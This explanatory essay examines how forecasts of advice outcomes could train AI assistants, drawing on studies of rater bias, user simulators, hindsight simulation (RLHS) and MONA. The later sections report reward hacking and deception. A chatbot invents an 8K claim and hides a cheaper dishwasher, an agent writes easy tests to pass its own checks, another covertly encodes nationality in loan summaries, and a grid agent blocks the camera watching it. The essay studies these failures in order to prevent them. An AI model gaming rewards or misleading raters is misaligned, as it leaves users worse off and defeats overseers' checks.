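In *When AI Gives Advice*, teachers, counsellors and others who give advice at work ranked four replies to a post about self-discipline, first by overall effectiveness and then by how much the person would benefit after following the advice for a few months. In the first study, with 161 raters, the AI replies' lead over Reddit comments was wider for long-term benefit than for overall effectiveness. In the second, with 49 raters, a Reddit comment that a language model had improved ranked first for overall effectiveness, but a GPT-4o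 reply edited in the same way ranked first for long-term benefit. When ranking long-term benefit, raters had to imagine that the person followed the advice consistently, so their rankings largely left out whether the person would follow it at all, which is one of the main things a forecaster should predict.

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, asked raters what the advice seeker would want now and what would help that person make progress in the longer term. Both questions call for forecasts, but the first is close to a quality label because it concerns the reply's immediate appeal.

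In their first study, 178 people compared a standard assistant with versions trained to imitate human advice from online forums. The imitators challenged users more, but often harshly and without offering a way forward. Each imitator beat the standard assistant only 23–25% of the time when raters ranked replies by immediate preference and 25–26% when they ranked by longer-term help, so the criterion made almost no difference.

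In the second study, one version of the assistant first learned from examples when to comfort people and when to challenge them, then trained on AI ratings of quality. It offered less emotional validation than the standard assistant and accepted the user's account of events less readily. The 159 raters placed it above the standard assistant 49.5% of the time for immediate preference and 56.3% of the time for longer-term help, a difference of 6.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 11.0).

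This fits the idea that the longer-term question makes raters give less weight to a pleasing tone. They were not simply rewarding bluntness, since raters in the first study had rejected the harsh replies on both questions. But the longer-term question asked what would help "even if it is less comforting", and this leading wording may have nudged raters towards the more challenging reply. They also rated this version's replies as slightly more likely to do harm, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. Without data on outcomes, nobody can tell whether the longer-term ranking reflects real benefit or a popular belief that good advice has to be uncomfortable.

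The AI ratings used to train this version covered tone, understanding of the situation, honesty, potential harm and padding. None was a forecast of what a particular user would do. Asking several specific quality questions may therefore give developers part of what they hope to get from forecasts.

The near-identical rankings in the first study do not show that the two questions are equally useful, either. In the label-error model, the average quality score and the average of the less appeal-sensitive forecasts correlate at 0.89, yet the quality average correlates with later benefit at 0.45 and the forecast average at 0.80. Only a trial that follows users can show whether one question is more useful than the other.

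### The halo effect

A form with several questions adds information only if annotators judge each question separately. People often let one overall impression decide all their answers, a tendency psychologists call the halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to Edward Thorndike's work in 1920 and quotes a later definition, "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes". An annotator who finds the flattering dog-treat reply irritating may predict a resignation, an empty savings account and a family row for that reason alone, and her forecasts would then add nothing to a single quality score.

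If k answers all correlate with one another at r, their average reduces random error only as much as this many independent answers would:

k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Seven answers that correlate at 0.3 are worth 2.5 independent ones. At 0.92 they are worth 1.1.

The higher figure comes from real data in the PRISM dataset, where participants scored the reply they had chosen on seven qualities, including factuality, creativity and safety. When Chen and colleagues averaged these scores for each of 21 models, the qualities correlated at 0.92, so a model that people found creative was usually one they also found factual. A halo effect could explain this, but some models may have been better at everything. Participants could also tell the qualities apart to some extent. For example, whether they said they had chosen a reply for its creativity was much more closely related to their creativity score for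 it than to their scores for the other six qualities.

AI raters can show the same problem. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-4 scored summaries for coherence and consistency in a single answer, and the two scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human raters. More recent evidence is more favorable to AI raters. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined the correlation between scores for separate traits of student essays, after removing the part that arises because good essays tend to be good in several ways. On one set of essays, the median remaining correlation was 0.19 for AI judges, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another set, it was 0.37 for the AI judges, and 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans.

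Going back to a single overall score would not solve the problem. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), one group of annotators marked specific errors while another gave overall quality scores, and the overall scores gave too little weight to factual errors. But *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on scoring guides, warns that every added criterion gives the answers more ways to influence one another, and that raters may ignore anything the guide leaves out. Three or four well-chosen forecast questions are probably better than ten.

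Raters can also consider each question separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had AI judges assess one criterion at a time for this reason. Developers can do the same with people by giving each question to a different annotator, although every annotator then has to read the whole exchange.

In the completed dog-treat form, the annotator disliked the flattering reply but still predicted that the woman would feel better right after reading it. Developers should hope to see forecasts that can differ from the annotator's own preference in this way. If an annotator's forecasts favour the same reply on every question, form after form, developers should read the written rationales to check whether each number has its own reasoning.

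### What a unit of information costs

The price of a label depends mainly on who does the work and how long it takes, because annotators spend most of their paid time reading and thinking. Raters in *When AI Gives Advice* earned $8 an hour and typically took 21 minutes to assess eight replies, or about 35 cents per reply. That paid for six ratings and a suggested improvement for each reply, as well as both sets of rankings. For *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), experts assessed AI replies to people seeking counselling. The human work took 218 hours, including training, and cost $10,528, or about $48 an hour. At that rate, a five-minute judgement costs about $4. The expert annotators for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) received the most, $250 an hour, which would make a five-minute judgement cost about $21.

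To compare value for money, developers need to know how much a label reduces their uncertainty about which reply is better. If the two replies are equally likely to be better beforehand, a choice that is correct with probability p supplies

1 + p·log₂ p + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. A choice that is right 60% of the time supplies 0.029 bits, and one that is right 65% of the time supplies 0.066. Both are far below the one bit that a choice could hold. The extra five percentage points more than double the information, so a forecast with that advantage would be worth a little over twice the price of a quality label.

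This comparison assumes that errors are independent. When raters share an error, buying more labels eventually stops helping, which strengthens the case for asking a better question. Suppose a forecast costs three times as much as a quality score, so that the budget for one reply buys either 15 quality scores or five forecasts. With the weights in the earlier table, the average of the 15 quality scores correlates with later benefit at 0.43. The average of five forecasts correlates at 0.63 if they give less weight to appeal than the quality scores do, but at only 0.34 if they are just as sensitive to appeal and noisier. Nobody has measured how much weight forecasts give to appeal, so we don't know whether they would be worth the higher price.

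The cheapest way to collect forecasts is to add a question to a quality-labelling task, since the annotator has already read the exchange. In *When AI Gives Advice*, the second ranking required only some extra thought and another round of dragging replies into order. But an annotator who has just scored a reply is especially likely to let the score influence the forecast. Developers could reduce this risk simply by putting the forecast questions first. They could then pay separate annotators to forecast the effects of a few hundred of the same replies without scoring them. If the two sets of forecasts differ little, the cheaper method is good enough.

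## Turning forecasts into a reward

A forecast form contains several numbers for each reply, but the training algorithm needs one. The simplest way to get it is to multiply each predicted effect by a weight and add up the results:

reward = Σ weight × predicted effect

Effects that developers want get positive weights, and effects they want to prevent get negative ones.

### Pleasure now and regret later

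Suppose annotators answer only two questions about the woman with the dog-treat plan. They give her a 90% chance of being pleased when she reads the flattering reply and a 40% chance of regretting her decision later. For the candid reply, they forecast 50% and 15%. If pleasure has a weight of 1 and regret a weight of −w, the rewards are

flattering reply: 0.9 − 0.4w

candid reply: 0.5 − 0.15w

The candid reply scores higher only if 0.25w exceeds 0.4, so w must be greater than 1.6. The flattering reply leads 0.50 to 0.35 when w = 1, but the candid reply leads 0.20 to 0.10 when w = 2. Two companies that agree on every forecast but choose different values of w could therefore train their assistants to give this woman opposite advice.

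Better forecasts still help. If annotators exaggerate how much candour hurts, and the user actually has a 70% chance of being pleased with the candid reply, that reply scores higher at any weight above 0.8. But however accurate the forecasts are, developers still have to decide how much regret a pleasant evening is worth.

A weight also has to reflect how serious an effect is, because "regret" could mean a wasted weekend or a lost home. Effects can also overlap. On the longer form, an empty savings account is one of the main reasons she might later call the reply unhelpful, so giving both answers full weight would count much of the same harm twice.

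Developers don't always need an exact weight. If one reply is better on every effect, it scores higher whatever the weights are. For other pairs, developers can work out the break-even weight, as above, and check whether it falls within the range that reasonable people would defend. If that range is 0.5 to 5, it includes the break-even weight for the dog-treat pair, so reasonable people could disagree about which reply is better because their values differ. Developers could then leave the pair out of the training data or rank the replies by the user's own priorities.

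### When good feelings are the whole reward

One option is to base the reward entirely on how good the user feels. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent, did this with simulated users. The language model DeepSeek-V3 played people who each had a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each reply from the assistant, it updated the person's emotion score, from 0 to 100, and wrote their next message. The assistant's reward was the final score, after at most ten turns.

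On a benchmark of emotional-support conversations, the best version of the small assistant improved from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leading model on that benchmark at the time. Its mathematical ability hardly changed. But DeepSeek-V3 normally played the users in both training and testing, so part of the improvement may come from learning which replies DeepSeek-V3 rates highly.

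During training, praise and expressions of deep empathy became much more common, while advice and analysis of the user's problem stayed rare. Wang, Ma and colleagues regard this as progress because they see quick advice as a shortcut that avoids real empathy. They may be right about users who mainly want to be heard. The best version also gave little advice, but over training that advice went from lowering users' emotion scores to raising them.

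But the reward did not measure whether the user's problem got smaller. In the dog-treat conversation, the date the money runs out is probably both the least comforting and the most useful part of the candid reply. Training an assistant only on the woman's mood does little to reward it for mentioning that date unless the simulated woman values bad news.

### Who sets the weights

Developers usually set the weights. When Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot partly on predicted heart emojis, they gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. Compared with no weight on hearts, a weight of 0.1 increased hearts by 9.7% in the live test and lowered the average helpfulness score by 4%. A weight of 0.3 increased hearts by 28% and lowered the helpfulness score by 16%.

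Han and colleagues thought that a weight of 0.1 struck a healthy balance. That may be sensible, but no experiment could show that 9.7% more hearts are worth a 4% loss of helpfulness. Both versions trained on hearts also had a more cheerful tone and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, although neither trait had a weight in the reward.

Annotators who give one overall verdict still have to weigh the predicted effects against each other. Each annotator applies private weights, and the reward model learns some average of them that nobody can inspect. If the weights are written in a formula, people can at least argue about them.

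The user could also influence the weights. Anderson and colleagues want them to depend on the situation and on a role the user picks for the assistant, such as a concierge who does what she asks, a collaborator who thinks with her, or a coach who challenges her. A user who picks the coach has accepted some short-term discomfort. What the user writes in the conversation matters too. If the woman says she would rather fail than never find out, annotators should also consider how much she might regret staying in her job.

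### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means overriding what people want for their own good. A reward that gives up some of the user's pleasure to spare her regret is open to this charge. The woman may have wanted encouragement, and a company she has no say in has decided that she should hear something else. Anderson and colleagues accept this concern. Pushback can become coercive, a product can press users towards one idea of a good life, and people often resist heavy-handed guidance.

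Their main reply is that users should choose. Anyone could leave the proposed well-being mode at any time. When the assistant disagreed with a user in that mode, it would briefly explain why, citing the evidence or the user's stated goals, and the user could overrule it. If the woman hears the objections and still wants to resign, the assistant should help her write the letter.

Training on immediate approval also involves a value judgment, because it gives later regret a weight of zero without asking users. This is a good reason to choose the weights openly, but it doesn't show which weights are right.

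Anderson and colleagues admit that an optional mode does not remove all paternalism, because default settings, labels and interface design still steer people, and they want someone to audit these design choices. A voluntary mode will also miss some of the people it could help. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people try three chatbots, just over half chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Switching those people to a coach against their wishes would be the paternalism that critics fear, so developers probably have to accept this limit.

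The choice of effect matters as much as the weight. If the reward penalises resignations, the assistant will learn to talk people out of resigning, including those whose plans are sound. If the assistant is instead rewarded when users correctly understand how long their savings will last, it has no reason to favour resigning or staying. Predicted understanding is therefore easier to defend than predicted behaviour. Predicted regret falls in between. It relies on the user's own later judgement, but people sometimes regret a reasonable gamble only because they were unlucky.

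A user's consent does not cover everyone the advice affects. The man with the long message about an old grievance can tell the assistant to ignore his own regret, but he cannot waive his brother's interests. Counting harm to other people is not paternalism, and Anderson and colleagues would limit such harm whatever the user prefers.

### From several forecasts to a training signal

Developers can apply the weights before or after they train the reward model. If they combine the forecasts before training, the reward model learns a single score, and they must retrain it whenever they change the weights. To apply the weights afterward, they can train a reward model with several small output layers, called heads, that share the rest of the network. One head predicts pleasure, another predicts regret, and a formula outside the network combines their predictions. Developers can then use different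 weights for the concierge and the coach without collecting new labels, and see which effect produced a high reward.

Separate heads do not guarantee separate information, because they will also learn any halo effect in the annotators' answers. Han and colleagues trained entirely separate reward models for hearts, helpfulness and safety, each on different data. They used each model only on the kinds of prompts it suited, and found this important.

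Anderson and colleagues sort the signals that developers could use for long-term well-being into three tiers by cost.

- The cheapest are features of a single reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether it invites the user to consider another person's perspective, or offers emotional support without endorsing her interpretation. Researchers would first have to check that these features really lead to better outcomes.
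- More expensive are value models, which predict how a conversation will eventually turn out from its first few turns.
- The most expensive is to compare whole conversations by their results, preferring those that left people with less regret or greater clarity. This requires following users over time.

Forecast labels could help with the second of the three tiers, though they are not a tier themselves. Training a value model requires examples of how conversations turned out, and annotators' forecasts could be used until real outcomes are available, but the model would then learn the annotators' mistakes.

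A value model is useful because a long conversation may produce only one result, and that result alone does not show which reply deserves the credit. Suppose the model estimates a 40% chance that the woman will be glad of the advice before the assistant replies. The estimate rises to 55% after the first reply and falls to 50% after the second. The conversation ends after a third reply, and six months later she is glad, which counts as 1. If each reply's reward is the change that follows it, the three rewards are +0.15, −0.05 and +0.50.

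These credits add up to 0.60, which is the outcome (1) minus the starting value (0.40). If she had not been glad, they would have added up to −0.40. The intermediate predictions always cancel out, and the starting value is the same whatever the assistant says, so the assistant can't raise its total credit by making the value model predict too high a value partway through.

This technique is called potential-based shaping. In general, it adds the following bonus to the ordinary reward at each step:

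γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ is the value model's prediction, s and s′ are the conversation before and after the step, and γ is a discount for later rewards. The example uses γ = 1 and sets Φ to 0 once the outcome is known. A poor value model can slow learning but does not change which behaviour receives the most total reward.

That protection depends on having a real outcome at the end. Anderson and colleagues point out that shaping helps assign credit but does not determine which outcome developers should aim for. If the final number is itself a forecast, its errors become part of the assistant's goal, and the assistant may learn to exploit them.

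Developers can also replace some weights with constraints. They might tell the algorithm to make users as pleased as possible, but only with replies whose predicted chance of regret is at most 20%. That limit allows the candid dog-treat reply but rules out the flattering one. A limit of 45% would allow both, and the flattering reply would win because it pleases users more. Choosing the limit is therefore a value judgement, just as choosing the weight was.

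Constraints suit serious harms, which no amount of pleasure should offset. They work less well when forecasts are rough, because a reply at 19% passes and one at 21% fails. Developers also need a rule for conversations in which every possible reply breaks the limit, such as one with a user who has already quit their job and has no savings left. Han and colleagues' chatbot said goodbye too often, and they suggest a constraint so that it would try to earn hearts only with replies that also score well for helpfulness. Anderson and colleagues would combine the two approaches by weighting aims such as support and truthfulness and setting firm limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation.

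### Learning from the user's next message

Several teams have trained on users' reactions instead of using annotators. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used the messages that users wrote after each reply in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In a sample of 10,000 such messages, 82% expressed no clear opinion of the reply, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive.

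To find more positive examples, the researchers also counted relevant follow-up questions as a good sign. After they discarded the unclear cases, they had 186,000 replies, each with one of four levels of satisfaction, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). Their reward model reads a new reply and predicts the level:

R = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. The prediction has a horizon of one message.

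Peng and colleagues used this reward to train Llama 3.1 8B, and its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. With a conventional reward model, the average rose to 60.4. The new reward model was also well calibrated when choosing between two replies, as its confidence differed from its accuracy by less than three percentage points on average. Accuracy here means how often it picked the reply that a benchmark counts as better, which is different from how often a user will be satisfied.

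Users' reactions can easily mislead a reward model. For example, people often complain when an assistant rightly refuses a dangerous request. The researchers corrected 572 labels of this kind, about 0.3% of the data. The smaller of their two reward models scored the proper refusal higher in 90.4% of test cases with the correction, but in 28.5% without it. Candid replies could be mislabelled in the same way. If the woman answers the candid reply with an angry message, the reply gets a bad label, which the correction for refusals would not fix.

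Immediate reactions are a poor guide to what users do later, even when models can predict the reactions well. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the predicted and actual rates of heart reactions correlated at 0.95. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 software developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant. About 8% of their messages showed a positive or negative feeling about the previous reply, while they clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down for only 0.6%. Automatic labels for these feelings matched human labels 75% of the time. But a developer's average feeling over four weeks correlated at only 0.15 with whether they used the assistant in the next four.

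### Simulating the next turns

Developers can also simulate the user's reaction. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a simulated user as one kind of text world model, a model that takes a situation and a possible action and describes in text what would happen next. With such a simulation, developers can try several replies to the same message, which is impossible with a real user.

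Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, used simulated conversations to rate replies to ambiguous questions. For example, someone who asks about "football" may mean either of two sports. Annotators who see only the first reply may prefer a complete answer that guesses the meaning over a clarifying question, because the benefit of asking comes a turn later. The researchers therefore simulated several users who wanted different answers. Each user responded to the clarifying question and received a final answer. The preferred first reply was the one that gave the most users what they wanted, with ties going to the direct answer.

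This method looks only one exchange ahead, but it raised F1 scores by four to five points over training on ordinary preferences. Assistants that always asked a question scored highest, but they would soon annoy real users. Assistants that could choose whether to ask gained less but still did better than those that never asked. The simulation also had an unusual advantage because the simulated users' questions had short factual answers that a program could check, whereas the dog-treat plan has no such answer key.

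Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the idea to writing, coding and mathematics. For each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for up to three more turns, and the reply earns the average score of these continuations:

score = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement

Task success is scored by comparing the final result with a reference solution. The second term penalises conversations that make the user read and write a lot, and λ sets how quickly the penalty grows. Another model rates engagement. The developers chose the weights for these terms.

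In simulated tests, the trained assistant did 18.5% better on the tasks than the best alternative. Then 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants. Those who used the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% faster than those who used the original model. This is the best evidence here that simulated reactions can help real people. The satisfaction scores are still immediate ratings, although writers can judge a finished document right away.

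Looking ahead also made the assistant less likely to answer clear questions directly. On a separate set of questions, it did so for 72% of the clear ones, down from 90% for the original model. But it asked for clarification in 53% of the ambiguous cases, up from 16%.

Most of these methods need a second model to judge the conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated users that judge it themselves. Because people often rephrase a request without saying that the last reply disappointed them, Google's simulator produces a private assessment before writing each message, including a short thought and a rating of the assistant's last reply from 1 to 5. The researchers trained it on WildChat conversations, with assessments that Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred.

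Across 909 conversations, the simulators' average ratings had correlations of 0.38 to 0.40 with those of real people. Models that were only instructed to act as users reached 0.24 to 0.34. By the formula used earlier for human forecasters, a correlation of 0.40 means ordering about 63% of pairs correctly. A single policy expert did about as well, but the simulators had the easier task of predicting how people rate a conversation they have just had.

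Naous and colleagues then used the ratings as a reward to train a small assistant. The share of requirements it met on a test of realistic requests rose from 28.8% to 41.4%. Training with the same simulator and a separate judge raised it to 41.1%, but using the simulator's own ratings took less than half the computing. A version of the simulator that produced only ratings predicted them slightly better than one that also wrote thoughts and reactions, though the fuller version wrote more realistic messages.

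The choice of simulated user affects the assistant as much as a choice of weights does. Wang, Ma and colleagues trained an assistant with simulated users who were more reserved and harder to please. It scored 66.4 on the usual benchmark instead of 79.2, though they had expected it to be more capable. It also did worse with the difficult users, probably because they gave it too little feedback to learn from. Work on user simulators by Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggests that even a simulated user who sounds real may react differently from the person it imitates.

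| Method | What it predicts or observes | Horizon | Tested with real users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | A heart emoji | Seconds | Yes, in a live test |
| Peng and colleagues | Satisfaction in the next message | One message | No, only on benchmarks |
| Zhang, Knox and Choi | Whether simulated users get the answer they wanted | One further exchange | No |
| Wu, Galley and colleagues | Task success, length and engagement | Up to three further turns | Yes, with 201 writers |
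| Wang, Ma and colleagues | A simulated user's mood | The end of the conversation | No |
| Naous and colleagues | A simulated user's rating of each reply | One turn at a time | The ratings were, but not the assistant |

All these horizons end with the conversation, whereas the woman's savings would last four months. Simulated turns could improve the advice she gets, for example by teaching the assistant to ask whether anyone shares her bills. But a forecaster would still have to predict whether she resigns and how she manages afterwards, and the developers would have to decide how much weight to give those predictions relative to her mood when she closes the chat.

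## Whether the model can mislead the forecaster, and whether to show raters outcomes

Forecasters read the assistant's reply before they predict its effects, so the reply can make their forecast more favorable without helping the user. Suppose the flattering reply to the dog-treat question also contains an invented reassurance, that most pet-food subscriptions cover their owner's bills within three months. Without this claim, the annotator put the chance of resignation at 60% and the chance that sales would then fall short at 70%, which gave a 42% chance that the savings would run out. With the claim, which she believes, she lowers the chance of poor sales to 30%. She also expects it to encourage the woman, so she raises the chance of resignation to 70%. Her forecast that the savings will run out falls to 21%. But the claim doesn't bring in customers, so if the woman resigns in 70% of cases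 and sales still fall short in 70% of those, the real risk has risen to 49%.

Training can make the forecaster's error larger, because the assistant earns a higher reward whenever a false reassurance makes the forecast more favorable, and so learns to write more of them. People also misjudge one another when nothing misleads them, but training doesn't increase those mistakes.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

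Liang and colleagues see this as a basic flaw in rating replies before anyone has seen their consequences. They compare two ways of valuing a reply, both based on the user's state of mind after the conversation, z, and the facts about the world, s. Let V(s, z) be how well things go on average for a user in state of mind z if the facts are s.

foresight value = average of V(s, z), using what the rater believes about s after the conversation

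hindsight value = average of V(s, z), using what a separate world model predicts about s

Both formulas include the user's state of mind because advice is supposed to influence what the user does. In the example, both calculations therefore use the 70% chance of resignation. The foresight value also uses the annotator's 30% estimate of the chance of poor sales, which the reply has distorted, while the hindsight value uses the actual 70% chance, which the reply doesn't change. An assistant can raise the foresight value by lying, but a lie raises the hindsight value only if it happens to lead the user to a better decision.

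The rater can be the user or an outsider. Both have read the reply, so it can mislead either of them.

### Rating replies after a simulated outcome

Letting real people act on bad advice and then collecting their ratings would be slow and often unethical. Liang and colleagues instead simulate the consequences, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). In their main experiment, they trained a shopping chatbot as follows.

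1. A program made up three products, such as televisions, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot saw the whole list, but the customer did not.
2. A language model played a customer with a firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked the chatbot about the products.
3. The customer bought one of the three or nothing.
4. The world model revealed the result. With "partial hindsight", the customer learned only limited facts, such as whether the purchase met the requirement. With "oracle hindsight", the customer learned everything.
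5. The customer compared visits to two shops and chose the more satisfactory service. These choices trained the chatbot.

For comparison, the researchers trained other chatbots in the standard way, with customers who made the last choice without learning the result. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B simulated the customers and served as the world model. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

The researchers scored how well the customer actually did, which they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. For a suitable product, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scores 1.

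Training on immediate choices made simulated customers more satisfied but left them worse off. With a small Llama 2 chatbot, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. In one conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate choices told a customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although the product list did not give its resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 set, the cheapest that definitely had 8K.

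The world model did not have to be especially good. When the small chatbot's own model supplied the outcomes, true utility was still 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the world model's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for distorting its answers. But a consistently wrong world model can still do harm. If it greatly overestimates how many dog-treat businesses succeed, the chatbot will learn to recommend resigning.

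Partial hindsight also allowed a subtler failure, because a rater who learns only what the user would learn can miss what the user never finds out. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The chatbot said that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it, learned that it met the requirement, and had no reason to complain, not knowing that the cheaper model would have saved $180.

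### How far ahead a simulation has to look

A simulation must stop somewhere. Suppose it covers N steps after the conversation, the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. Cutting off the later steps can change the estimated difference between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

This is the sum of the largest possible differences after step N. With γ = 0.9 and a reward range of 1, this sum is 9 at N = 0, about 1.1 at N = 20 and 0.05 at N = 50. The largest possible difference over all time is 10, so a rater who stops at N = 0 could miss almost all of it, while one who sees 50 steps would miss very little. If each step is a week, 20 steps would end just after the woman's savings run out.

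Liang and colleagues treat standard RLHF as the case N = 0, where the bound describes a rater who ignores everything that happens later. A forecaster tries to estimate what happens later, so the bound is less damaging to forecasts than this treatment suggests. Her error depends on how well she predicts and how far the reply misleads her, and the formula covers neither. The formula also assumes that the simulated steps are correct, so it measures only the effect of stopping early.

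### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people in the United States. Each participant was given a requirement for a product, asked one of the chatbots about the product's features or price, decided whether to buy, and then rated their satisfaction. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated their satisfaction again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

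| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate choices (RLHF) | Chatbot trained with simulated hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People could barely tell the chatbots apart until they learned the result. The average customer of the RLHF chatbot did worse than someone who bought nothing. This is good evidence that ratings given on the spot can miss serious harm, and that using simulated consequences can produce a chatbot that is better for real people.

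The experiment is weaker evidence against forecast labels. The raters whose judgments were used to train the chatbots were language models. In a separate check, their preferences matched the majority view of 30 people in all ten scenarios, but ten simple shopping scenarios are a narrow test. More importantly, the raters were asked which shop's service was more satisfactory. Liang and colleagues treat immediate satisfaction as a stand-in for a prediction of the outcome, but no rater had to estimate the chance that the television would have 8K resolution. A customer who believed the chatbot might still have given a high number, though an explicit question might have led some customers to notice that they had only the seller's word for it.

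The customers also could not see the product facts. The simulated outcome revealed whether the television met the requirement, but an annotator with the product list would have known this before the purchase. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether raters needed to see the outcome or only the facts. Immediate satisfaction was significantly correlated with true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not among users of the other chatbot. This suggests early ratings can be informative when the chatbot tells the truth.

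### Rewarding predictions and never outcomes

Showing raters what happened can give an AI system a reason to make results look better than they are, even though it seems obviously better than making raters guess. Suppose the assistant also manages the woman's accounts, and its developers check her balance after six months. It could encourage her to resign and then postpone her bills until the day after the check. Together, these steps would make a failing business look sound and earn the assistant a reward that neither step would earn alone.

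*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. The paper is mainly concerned with future AI agents whose plans people cannot follow well enough to check. Its solution, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is to reward each action according to an overseer's prediction of how useful it will be, without letting the overseer see what the action leads to.

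Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards:

r(s₁, a₁) + γ·r(s₂, a₂) + γ²·r(s₃, a₃) + …

Here s is the situation at each step and a is the agent's action. MONA trains the agent to choose each action only for

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

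Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by setting that thing directly. They prove that an ordinary agent has control incentives over the present state and reward and over all later ones, while a MONA agent has them only over the present state, the immediate reward and the approval. A MONA agent would gain nothing by postponing the woman's bills to improve a later balance, because the later balance is not part of its reward. It does still gain by making the overseer think that an action will turn out well, because its reward includes the overseer's approval.

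The researchers tested this by giving ordinary and MONA agents the same rewards and changing only whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but very easy tests. It scored higher than the MONA agent on its own tests but lower on a set the researchers had held back.

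In another test, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its own summary. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time, and they penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent covertly conveyed nationality through the summary's tone. Given identical figures, it praised a Welsh applicant's "very low debt-to-income ratio" and warned about an English applicant's lack of disposable income. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality.

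The overseer's predictions did not have to be exact. In a small grid game, the intended task was to push one block into a hole, but the agent could earn more by blocking the camera that watched the hole and pushing in two blocks. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval. The agent performed the task more reliably with accurate approval, but even with large errors, the researchers found a planning horizon at which it did well without blocking the camera. This is encouraging for forecast labels, which also contain a lot of random error. But the errors in the game did not depend on the agent's actions, so the test does not cover replies that mislead their forecaster.

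When approval came from outcomes instead of predictions, reward hacking returned.

Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways to produce approval by expected safety. The safest is for the overseer to approve only actions that would help if the overseer then finished the task. The second safest is to predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, which is essentially a forecast label. They think this will often be the best choice. Simulated outcomes rank lower, and real outcomes rank last.

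A middle option between the overseer's own predictions and simulated outcomes is to use predictions from someone more capable, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. A better forecaster isn't necessarily a safer one. Traders might spot the nationality hidden in a loan summary, correctly predict that the agent will earn a high reward, and push up its approval without telling anyone why. Developers who hire expert forecasters face a similar risk if they ask only for a number, because the experts may have based it on something the developers would have wanted to forbid. Written rationales make such problems easier to catch.

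### When a model supplies the approval

In practice, a reward model trained on forecasts would have to supply the approval, because people cannot judge every reply during training. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this arrangement on a small scale in the grid game. It replaced perfect approval with the difference between the predictions of two simple classifiers, one trained to predict the intended behaviour and the other to predict hacking.

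| Training | Hacked the reward | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never hacked the reward, but it seldom did anything useful. Heath warns that an agent that fails at almost everything gets few opportunities to hack. His best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of his settings had a single run. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring the hacking back. The classifiers also learned from examples of hacking, which developers won't have for undiscovered tricks. These pilot runs show only that results from perfect approval may not carry over to a reward model.

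### Which problem each method solves

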